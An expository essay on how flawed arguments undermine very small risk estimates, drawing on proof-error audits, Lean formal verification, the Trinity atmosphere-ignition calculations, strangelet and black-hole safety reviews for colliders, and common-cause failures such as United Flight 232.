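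Small slips are much more common. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors, and audits found errors in roughly 88% of spreadsheets in everyday use. Ord and colleagues used the hospital data on drug doses to guess that people make one mistake per thousand simple calculations. The longer an argument is, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. One analysis of collider safety took around 30 steps. An argument of that length has a 0.3% chance of containing an error if the error rate is one per 10,000 steps, and about a 3% chance if it is one per thousand.

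These rates do not apply directly to a careful report on a possible catastrophe. When the security expert Bruce Schneier posted the paper's abstract on his blog under the title *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a commenter called JP fairly objected that safety reports on colliders had received far more scrutiny than the average argument. Many errors are also harmless. For example, a rounding slip can't overturn a conclusion with a thousandfold margin.

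Other differences make risk reports less reliable. A hospital can discover a wrong dose from its effect on the patient, but nobody can check a one-in-a-billion forecast of the end of the world against its outcome. Modellers who want to find safety or danger are also prone to find it. Lottery operators handle chances below one in a million very well, but they know exactly how the draw works and can count the winners. The figures from hospitals and journals therefore support the claim that P(not A) is far above one in a billion, but do not show that it is one in a thousand.

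### Errors in published proofs

Pure mathematics should have a lower failure rate than other fields, since a proof needs no theory of nature and no measurements. But mathematicians still make many mistakes, and AI systems can now look for them on a large scale. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, gives results for 656 papers posted online before August 2026. A search for counterexamples found a major error, one that required reworking a central claim, in about 6% of the papers. Another 30% had an error that was easy to fix.

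Rivin's *From Euler to Today* (2025) reports a scan of more than 65,000 mathematics papers that found error rates from 3.6% to 13.6%, depending on the field. Automated checkers raise false alarms. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of papers about AI, human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes that a checker had flagged, or 83%. Checkers can also miss mistakes, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than the measured one.

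Very few of these errors lead to a retraction. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, all of them real. He writes that mathematicians rarely correct such mistakes in public, and that the corrections survive only as shared knowledge among specialists. This supports the view of Ord and colleagues that retractions greatly understate the number of flaws.

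Even so, the essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects evidence that most theorems with flawed proofs are true. Ralph Boas, who edited the journal *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most of the new results in the papers it reviewed were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting mistakes in David Hilbert's papers for a German collected edition. She could repair all but one of the papers without major changes to the theorems.

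In the formula, P(not A) may therefore be high for mathematics, while the chance that a flawed argument has a false conclusion is fairly low. Mathematicians seem to have a good sense of which statements are true before they can prove them. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, doubts that risk assessors have a similar "nose for truth", because their field is messy and crosses several disciplines. The instinct sometimes fails even in mathematics. Many topologists built a large body of conjectures on the belief that a certain type of geometric object existed in infinitely many dimensions. In 2009 three mathematicians proved that it does not exist in dimension 254 or above.

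### What a machine-checked proof removes

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for people. Writing such proofs used to be extremely slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

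Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what a thorough check involves. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria, all of which the proof met:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
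3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Several separately written checking programs accept the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled without errors and that its main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. A proof that passes such checks is very unlikely to contain a mistake in its reasoning.

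The chance that a computer-checked proof is wrong is not quite zero, because the checking programs can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a statement about sequences of whole numbers. AI had helped to produce the disproof, which passed Lean's own checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and the false proof exploited both. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

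Lean now comes with formally verified checkers. One of these, con-leche, has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that a compiler bug could still cause an error. The developers also translated con-leche into another programming language, Rust, to create a checker called con-ron, because the same compiler bug is very unlikely to occur in both languages. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 checkers that developers can now compare, and has not yet seen an AI system exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

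A larger gap lies between the formal statement and what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers when n is at least 3. But the code uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement therefore compiles even though it is false and no proof of it would compile.

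Mistakes like this are common when people first write a statement in code. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems by hand and reviewed the results. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. They also found that seven of the original papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

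Sometimes the code does not cover the main claim. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that for around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three papers within a day because of errors; none of the three had a Lean proof.

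A correct formal proof also does not show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system can change an argument's meaning while translating it into formal language and still produce a valid proof. They find that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean theorem still holds, but anyone relying on the written argument needs to check it separately.

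In a risk report, a machine-checked proof can bring the chance of a calculation error close to zero, but it can't test the theory or the model behind the calculation. A formal proof could establish that an asteroid with a given position and velocity will miss the Earth if Newton's laws hold, but not that astronomers measured the position correctly. A formal proof of Castle Bravo's yield that started from the designers' model would have confirmed their wrong prediction.

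Suppose the theory behind a report has a one-in-10,000 chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculations each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that the argument fails is then about 0.21%. Removing every calculation error lowers it to 0.11%, which barely helps if the risk in the report is one in a billion, because 0.11% is still about a million times larger.

### Objections to the formula

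Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, extra uncertainty lowers an estimate as often as it raises it. But their correction raises the estimate whenever P(X | not A) is above the reported figure, and almost any value is above one in a billion. The same correction would lower the estimate in a report that called a catastrophe nearly certain. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* gives a related reason why errors in predictions of extinction tend to exaggerate the danger. If a calculation implies that an asteroid will kill everyone, the outcome is the same if the asteroid is actually twice as deadly, but humanity survives if it is half as deadly.

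A commenter called Randall made a stronger version of the objection on Schneier's blog, arguing that a flaw in a proof of safety does not make the thing dangerous. If one paper in 10,000 is wrong, a paper arguing that its author won't be impaled by a pink unicorn does not leave a 0.01% chance of impalement. This is correct, and the formula accounts for it by multiplying the chance of a flaw by P(X | not A). For unicorns, P(X | not A) is minuscule because many simple facts besides the paper rule them out. It is harder to be so confident about a new kind of experiment, where a different theory might predict a very different risk.

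Critics also worry that the method would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so there is some tiny chance that it will, and the stakes are enormous. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two expected losses cancel out.

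Another commenter, Rob Adams, answered with the "pencilet", a parody of a hypothetical particle that could turn the Earth into strange matter. In Adams's theory, all matter is really pencil in its lowest state, and a pencil that hits the ground fast enough will convert the universe. Adams gives physicists' arguments against this a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, and the theory a 10% chance of being true if they are. That makes the risk 10⁻⁵. With six billion people alive, the expected loss is 60,000 deaths. (Adams wrote "in the millions", which is itself a calculation error.)

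The weak point in the parody is the 10%. If physicists were wrong about pencils, countless other invented theories would be equally plausible, including some in which *failing* to drop the pencil is fatal. In contrast, physicists proposed strange matter for reasons unrelated to stopping colliders, and a collider can produce the feared collisions only if someone turns it on. The risks of acting and not acting therefore cancel out only when there is no more reason to expect disaster from acting than from not acting. This condition doesn't specify exactly how much evidence a mechanism needs to count as plausible.

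The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it, as its authors acknowledge. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reported one in a billion should be taken at face value. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, still a hundred times the reported figure. The result stays high because the larger number dominates the average. But the same arithmetic would let any alarming argument raise the estimate. Someone who gave just a 1% weight to a claim that the risk was 1% would arrive at no less than one in 10,000. The weight therefore needs its own justification, which here is the evidence that arguments often fail.

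The most damaging objection is that P(X | not A) may be as hard to know as P(X). JP called P(X | not A) nearly impossible to determine. Carlo Graziani, another commenter on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, complained that multiplying unknowable probabilities gives "illustrative, but utterly uninformative answers". The complaint has force because the overall risk depends heavily on P(X | not A). Suppose P(not A) is one in a thousand and the reported risk is one in a billion. If P(X | not A) is one in ten, the overall risk is 10⁻⁴. If it is one in a million, the overall risk is 2 × 10⁻⁹, only twice the reported figure.

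Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to use, and suggest working backwards from the risk society would accept. Suppose the limit is 1,000 expected deaths from a project that might kill 6.5 billion people. Then P(X | not A) × P(not A) must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only one such argument in 10,000 fails, P(X | not A) must be below 0.15%. The project's supporters then have to give a reason for believing it is that low. In Ord and colleagues' view, the safety report for the Large Hadron Collider did not give one.

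This reply doesn't estimate the risk, but it shows what a safety argument has to establish. How hard that is depends on what evidence remains if the argument fails. If astronomers miscalculate one asteroid's path, they can still use the record of how often asteroids hit the Earth. An experiment that nobody has ever run has no such record, which is why Graziani's distinction between risks with some data and risks with none is useful here. For such an experiment, P(X | not A) is close to the probability a reader would have assigned to X without the report, and the formula doesn't provide that probability.

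### How a second argument helps

Although any argument might be flawed, a second argument for safety can lower the estimated risk, because the risk is then unknown only if both arguments fail. Suppose two independent arguments each put the risk at one in a billion, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. Both fail with probability one in a million. If the catastrophe would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance, these cases add 10⁻⁹ to the risk. The total is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, compared with about 10⁻⁶ for one argument alone.

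This large improvement depends on the two arguments failing independently. If the second argument fails in one out of every ten cases where the first does, perhaps because both use the same theory, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. The total chance of catastrophe is then about 10⁻⁷, some fifty times higher than with independent failures. The failure of two solid-looking arguments would also suggest that scientists had misunderstood something basic, so catastrophe may be more likely than after a single failure.

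The choice of second argument should therefore depend on which part of the first is most doubtful. When another team repeats a calculation, it can catch an arithmetical mistake but not an error in a model that both teams share. A different theory or model that leads to the same answer gives more protection. Ord and colleagues also recommend testing a model's predictions against the outcomes of smaller and more common disasters. They suggest having a "blue" team try to assess the risk objectively and a "red" team try to show that the danger is real, with each repeatedly criticising the other's work. They expect such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, though they offer no measurements of the effect.

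## Physicists' calculations of planetary risk

At least twice, physicists have had to work out in advance whether an experiment could destroy the world, first before the atomic bomb test of 1945 and then before a new generation of particle colliders began opening in about 2000. Both times they concluded that it could not. However, the numbers that reached the public measured very different things, and no one has found a calculation supporting at least one of them.

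### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but its heat might also cause fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Air is mostly nitrogen. If nitrogen nuclei fused and released enough heat to make nearby nuclei fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

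Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took this worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan. Nautilus dates the visit to July 1943, but *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) puts it in the summer of 1942, which fits the memory of Hans Bethe, who was at the Berkeley meeting. In a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei, which repel each other electrically, could get close enough to fuse, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. But according to Bethe, Compton never saw this calculation or the better ones that Emil Konopinski later made at Los Alamos.

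### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure for the risk comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but it was "slightly less", so the project continued.

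Compton could have chosen the limit in Buck's passage himself, but the result it reports needed a calculation. The physicist Adrian Kent looked for one, and in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) he finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The surviving technical report gives no probability, nor anything from which a reader could derive one.

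Compton may not have given Buck the number. Kent infers that he did, because Compton never corrected the article, even though it made him look willing to gamble with the future of humanity. Nautilus points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. In the 1970s Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but in 2000 he suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head". He also called it "far, far too large".

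Later writers changed the number's meaning and then its value. In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley cited three in a million as the risk itself. An addendum to Horgan's interview gives the odds as one in three million, which is one-ninth of that.

If the figure was a limit, it was the most risk Compton would accept, not an estimate of how likely nitrogen was to ignite. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million was an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, without counting future generations.

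### Energy gained and energy lost

The technical report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the first bomb test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. It therefore can't be the document that cleared the test, although Bethe recalled that the question was settled before the test. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) lists the report as declassified on 2 February 1973, so the release year of 1979 given by Wiescher and Langanke must be a mistake.

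A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy to its surroundings, so the report compares these two rates.

The three physicists based the energy gain on a reaction in which two nitrogen nuclei fuse and then break up into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that, at high enough energies, any two nuclei that touched would react.

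Fast nuclei lose some of their energy to the electrons around them, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes from the hot region and can't keep the reaction going.

The report defines a "safety factor" as the ratio of loss to gain. If it is above one, the fire goes out. The calculated factor stayed above one at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter and was less than three at about 100 billion degrees. Only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. With bombs that large, the electrons would also lose energy by scattering light, a process Compton had discovered, and this would cool the air further.

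A safety factor of three means that fusion would have to release energy three times as fast as the authors assumed before the fire could spread, and they had already assumed a very high rate. It does not mean that the chance of disaster is one in three, and it does not cover processes missing from the model. As Kent notes, the authors left open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They also asked for further work because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory basis in experiment.

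### Bethe's claim that ignition was impossible

Bethe (1946) had published his argument five months before the date of the secret report. He used the temperatures that real bombs produce, and so found a much larger margin. Most of a bomb's weight is inert material that absorbs heat, so the surrounding air or water reaches only about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there the most important reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. Stars sustain such slow reactions because their heat takes so long to escape, but a small volume of hot water would lose its heat almost at once. Even at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions would replace at most one part in 10²⁶ of that heat.

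When Dudley revived the fear in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In one sense this is right, because the laws of physics either allow nitrogen to burn in this way or they don't, just as a number is either prime or composite. Ignition has no fixed chance of happening on each test. But anyone deciding whether to go ahead in 1945 still had to judge how likely it was that Bethe and his colleagues had made a serious mistake. Wiescher and Langanke argue that without measurements of how readily nitrogen fuses, nobody could call ignition impossible.

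The missing measurements mattered less than this suggests, because the physicists chose assumptions that made ignition look easier than it was. Bethe even allowed for the strongest possible resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily, and the result was still many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. He was also applying the theory at energies below those normal in laboratories, where experiments on light nuclei had always confirmed it.

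Stars also provided evidence that did not depend on the calculation. They contain the same elements as air and water, at higher temperatures. If those elements burned easily, the stars would already have consumed them. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, since astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars also came from theory. Still, it gives a reason to think that the air would probably not have ignited even if his calculation had been wrong, which makes argument failure much less alarming.

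Later work strengthened the case. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. After Dudley's article, the Livermore weapons laboratory simulated a 375-megaton explosion, more than seven times as powerful as the largest ever tested. According to Batzel, the laboratory's director, the simulation made nitrogen react far more readily than was physically plausible. The reactions in the air still died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. Livermore also modelled a sea with over 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, and found that it added only 0.006% to the bomb's energy. Even a sea of pure heavy water, in which all the hydrogen is deuterium, did not burn.

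Compton would have learned more from these margins than from "three in a million", which gave physicists nothing to check. A physicist who doubted Bethe could take any of his assumptions and work out how wrong it would have to be for his conclusion to fail.

### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos made a serious error in 1954, eight years after the report on igniting the air. Its designers left the reaction of lithium-7 out of their model of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, and on 1 March the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord and colleagues note that the designers knew the stakes were high.

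Castle Bravo's yield was between 1.9 and 3.8 times the prediction. An error of that size in the fusion rate could have used up the safety factor of less than three that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found at extreme temperatures, but it would have made no practical difference to Bethe's factor of 10²⁶. The comparison is rough, because a bomb's yield and a reaction rate are different quantities. Bethe's result was also less vulnerable to an overlooked reaction. Engineers designed Castle Bravo's fuel to burn, and one overlooked reaction in such a device can add a lot of energy. Ordinary air is so far from burning that an overlooked reaction would need to be enormously stronger than the known ones to ignite it.

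### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. As Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), some people feared in 1999 that it would create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them in *Scientific American*, but his reply mentioned another possibility, the strangelet, which the press then reported on.

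A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how one might be dangerous. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract a positively charged nucleus and might absorb it. The larger strangelet could then become negative again, for example by capturing electrons, and absorb another nucleus. In the worst case, this would continue until the Earth had become a ball of strange matter about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless because it would attract electrons and behave like an ordinary atom.

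Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions, all of which a disaster would require:

1. Strange matter is stable in large amounts.
2. Very small pieces of it last long enough to come to rest in ordinary matter.
3. Its most stable form has a negative charge.
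4. A collision between nuclei can produce such a piece.

The reviewers considered every condition unlikely, especially the fourth. Strangelets would be cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, and physicists have compared making one there to making an ice cube in a furnace. The reviewers also used data on how often particles clump together in lower-energy collisions to estimate that a typical dangerous strangelet would appear about once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making one in that time was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

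### The cosmic-ray argument

That estimate relies on a theory that is hard to apply to strange matter, so physicists also looked for natural collisions like those in the machine. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting each other and other matter for billions of years. If each collision had a probability p of causing a disaster, N collisions would cause N × p disasters on average. If N collisions have caused none, p is probably not much larger than 1/N.

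Piet Hut and Martin Rees applied this argument in 1983 to a different fear, that a violent collision could shift empty space into a more stable state and destroy everything. They found that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would add very little to that number.

The Moon's survival is some evidence that colliders won't produce a dangerous strangelet, but collisions on the Moon differ from those in a collider. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times. Because these cosmic rays hit stationary nuclei, the debris flies off at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up before it stopped. In a collider, two beams meet head-on,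 and a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive.

Dar and colleagues avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Let p be the probability that a collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Over ten billion years, such collisions would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in every cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
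2. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average.
3. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would then lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p of them each year.
4. Each of these stars would explode rather like a supernova. A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed a new kind that added half as many again. The loss must therefore be below 2.5 × 10⁻³ stars per year, which makes p less than 10⁻¹⁹.
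5. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

### What the bound measured

The figure of 2 × 10⁻⁹ is an upper limit, because a larger risk would have left visible traces in the sky. The actual risk could be exactly zero, as Kent thinks current theory implies. The limit varies enormously with the assumptions. The table shows limits on the chance of disaster over RHIC's planned ten years.

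| Evidence | What a dangerous strangelet requires | Upper limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernovae | Iron nuclei and lower energies are enough | 10⁻²¹ | Jaffe and colleagues |
| The Moon | Iron nuclei and lower energies are enough | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Jaffe and colleagues |
| Supernovae | Very heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Dar and colleagues |
| Supernovae | The same, but it consumes stars very slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Dar and colleagues |
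| The Moon | Very heavy nuclei, but lower energies are enough | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Jaffe and colleagues |
| The Moon | Iron nuclei are enough, but only at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | Jaffe and colleagues |
| The Moon | Very heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy | no useful limit | Jaffe and colleagues |

The collider is the same in every row, so the differences between rows don't reflect differences in its danger. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, is another example. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for its collisions of heavy nuclei, which makes the limit on the yearly risk roughly one in 10,000. The margin is smaller because cosmic rays of such high energy are rarer, so fewer comparable collisions have occurred in nature. It doesn't mean that the LHC was 53,000 times more dangerous.

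The physicists sometimes treated these limits as guarantees. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But if the risk were as high as their limit allowed, a run of that length would have about a 63% chance of producing a dangerous strangelet. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of around one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After criticism from Kent, the reviewers removed such remarks and said that they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. But as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly on the strength of the original version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it.

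Kent proposes testing any such limit by asking whether people would go ahead if they knew that the risk was exactly that high. With six billion people alive, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of disaster means 120 expected deaths, and he doubts that any government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. British rules on nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk to a small group of people below one in a million. Scaled up to the whole population, the same standard would require a risk of disaster well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Alvaro de Rújula, who co-wrote the paper with the supernova argument, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. The multiplication is a sound test of whether the limit is reassuring by itself, but it would be wrong to report 120 as the expected number of deaths from running RHIC.

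### The physicists' answer

Jaffe and colleagues reply that their case never rested mainly on the limits. To evade both the lunar and the supernova limits, a strangelet must form only when very heavy nuclei collide at RHIC's energy, and it must emerge almost at rest. It must also last more than a ten-millionth of a second, so that it can reach solid matter on Earth, yet decay long before a star could sweep it up in space. The reviewers admit that under these assumptions, observation alone gives no fully satisfactory limit. But the assumptions remove evidence of safety without making a strangelet any easier to produce, and the theoretical reasons against one still stand. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, agrees that the flaws he found in the limits do not affect those theoretical reasons.

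This is a good answer to anyone who takes a weak limit as evidence of danger, but it makes safety depend on theory again. The limits had been attractive because they seemed to avoid that. The physicists Glashow and Wilson, whom Kent quotes, thought that the word "unlikely", however often repeated, "just isn't enough" when the Earth is at stake. The four conditions would give strong protection if the reasons for doubting each were independent, but they all rely on the same theory of quarks.

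### Thirty steps and a missed flaw

The supernova argument has about 30 steps. Assuming one step in 10,000 goes wrong, Ord and colleagues put the chance of an error in the argument at 0.3%, which is more than a million times the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹. Most such errors would do little harm. A tenfold mistake in the number of cosmic rays, for example, would change the limit but leave it small. Errors that remove the limit completely, such as overlooking strangelets that decay in space, are more serious.

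Reviewers did miss one error of principle. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence that planets are safe, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected the argument with a model of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² per year.

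Ord and colleagues treat this as proof that experts can miss a significant flaw in a safety argument. That is fair, but the corrected figure was reassuring. The flaw also matters less for the supernova argument, because astronomers can survive the explosions of stars in other galaxies and count them. The new figure is itself open to doubt because it depends on the model of planet formation and on parts of the original Brookhaven analysis.

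### Layered arguments for the Large Hadron Collider

In 1999 black holes seemed the easiest danger to dismiss. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that even on generous assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10²² times too weak to form one. That margin is large enough to cover almost any error in the inputs, but the calculation assumes that gravity at tiny distances follows the familiar laws. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for ruling out black holes in present-day accelerators. Some physicists came to think that the LHC might produce them if space has extra dimensions. The black hole calculation depended on theory alone, without the independent support that the stars gave Bethe's.

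Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, through a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined what would happen if it did not. Ord and colleagues describe their analysis as three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

1. Several different physical theories imply that small black holes decay quickly.
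2. If they don't decay, they would probably keep any electric charge they had. The Earth would stop charged black holes made by cosmic rays, so it would already have encountered the danger. Only black holes that never evaporate but quickly lose their charge could pass harmlessly through the Earth when cosmic rays make them, yet be dangerous when a collider does.
3. If stable, neutral black holes do exist, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than its natural lifetime or grow quickly in dense matter. In the second case cosmic rays would long ago have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, the very dense remains of dead stars, and astronomers can see old ones.

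Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, but wrote that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Their argument is more informative than a single number because it shows what would have to be wrong before the Earth was in danger. But its three layers are not independent. If the first failed, physicists would have misunderstood black holes, which would make the second less trustworthy. Suppose, for illustration, that the first layer has a one-in-100 chance of failing. If it fails, the second has a one-in-two chance of failing, and if both fail, the third has a one-in-ten chance. The chance that all three fail is then one in 2,000. The third is less likely to fail than the second in this example because it relies on observations of real stars, though it still needs a model of how black holes would grow inside them.

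Ord and colleagues praised this layering but did not think it settled the matter. They wanted a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics to estimate the chance that the argument was flawed and the chance of disaster if it was. The group would also decide how many expected deaths would be acceptable and how much future generations should count. They thought the LHC would very likely start without such a study.

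## Multiplying and adding small probabilities

Multiplying small probabilities soon gives extremely small ones. The method is safe for Miller–Rabin because the program draws a new random base for every round. Nobody makes such draws for safeguards in the world. Two alarms may share a power supply, and two inspectors may have trained under the same teacher. For any three failures A, B and C, the rule that always holds is:

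P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Multiplying the plain probabilities is a shortcut that works only for independent failures.

### Common-cause failure

Suppose a laboratory keeps a deadly virus behind three layers of protection, and each layer fails one time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹. But suppose one failure in 100 has a *common cause*, a single event such as an earthquake that defeats all three layers. That event alone has probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the first answer. In the rule above, the three factors are now about 0.001, 0.011 and 0.91. Once two layers have failed, a common cause is the most likely explanation, so the third layer has probably failed too.

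The table shows what extra layers achieve in each case.

| Layers | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if 1% of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The second layer still helps a great deal, but the third and fourth add almost nothing. To claim a failure probability of even 2 × 10⁻⁹ for three layers, an engineer would have to show that only about one failure in a million has a common cause, and few safeguards have failed often enough for anyone to know that.

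The DC-10 airliner had three independent hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Flying*, John Gallipault, director of a private aviation safety institute, said that design engineers expected all three to fail "something like once every 300 years". In July 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three. NASA (2008) calls this a common-cause failure and notes that the flight manual had procedures for losing one or two systems but not three.

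The crash alone does not refute the engineers' figure. If they meant one such accident in 300 years across the whole fleet, which had flown for about 18 years, the chance of one by then was about 6%. The way the crash happened is stronger evidence against the figure, because a calculation that multiplies the probabilities of three separate hydraulic failures leaves out the chance that one engine failure causes all three.

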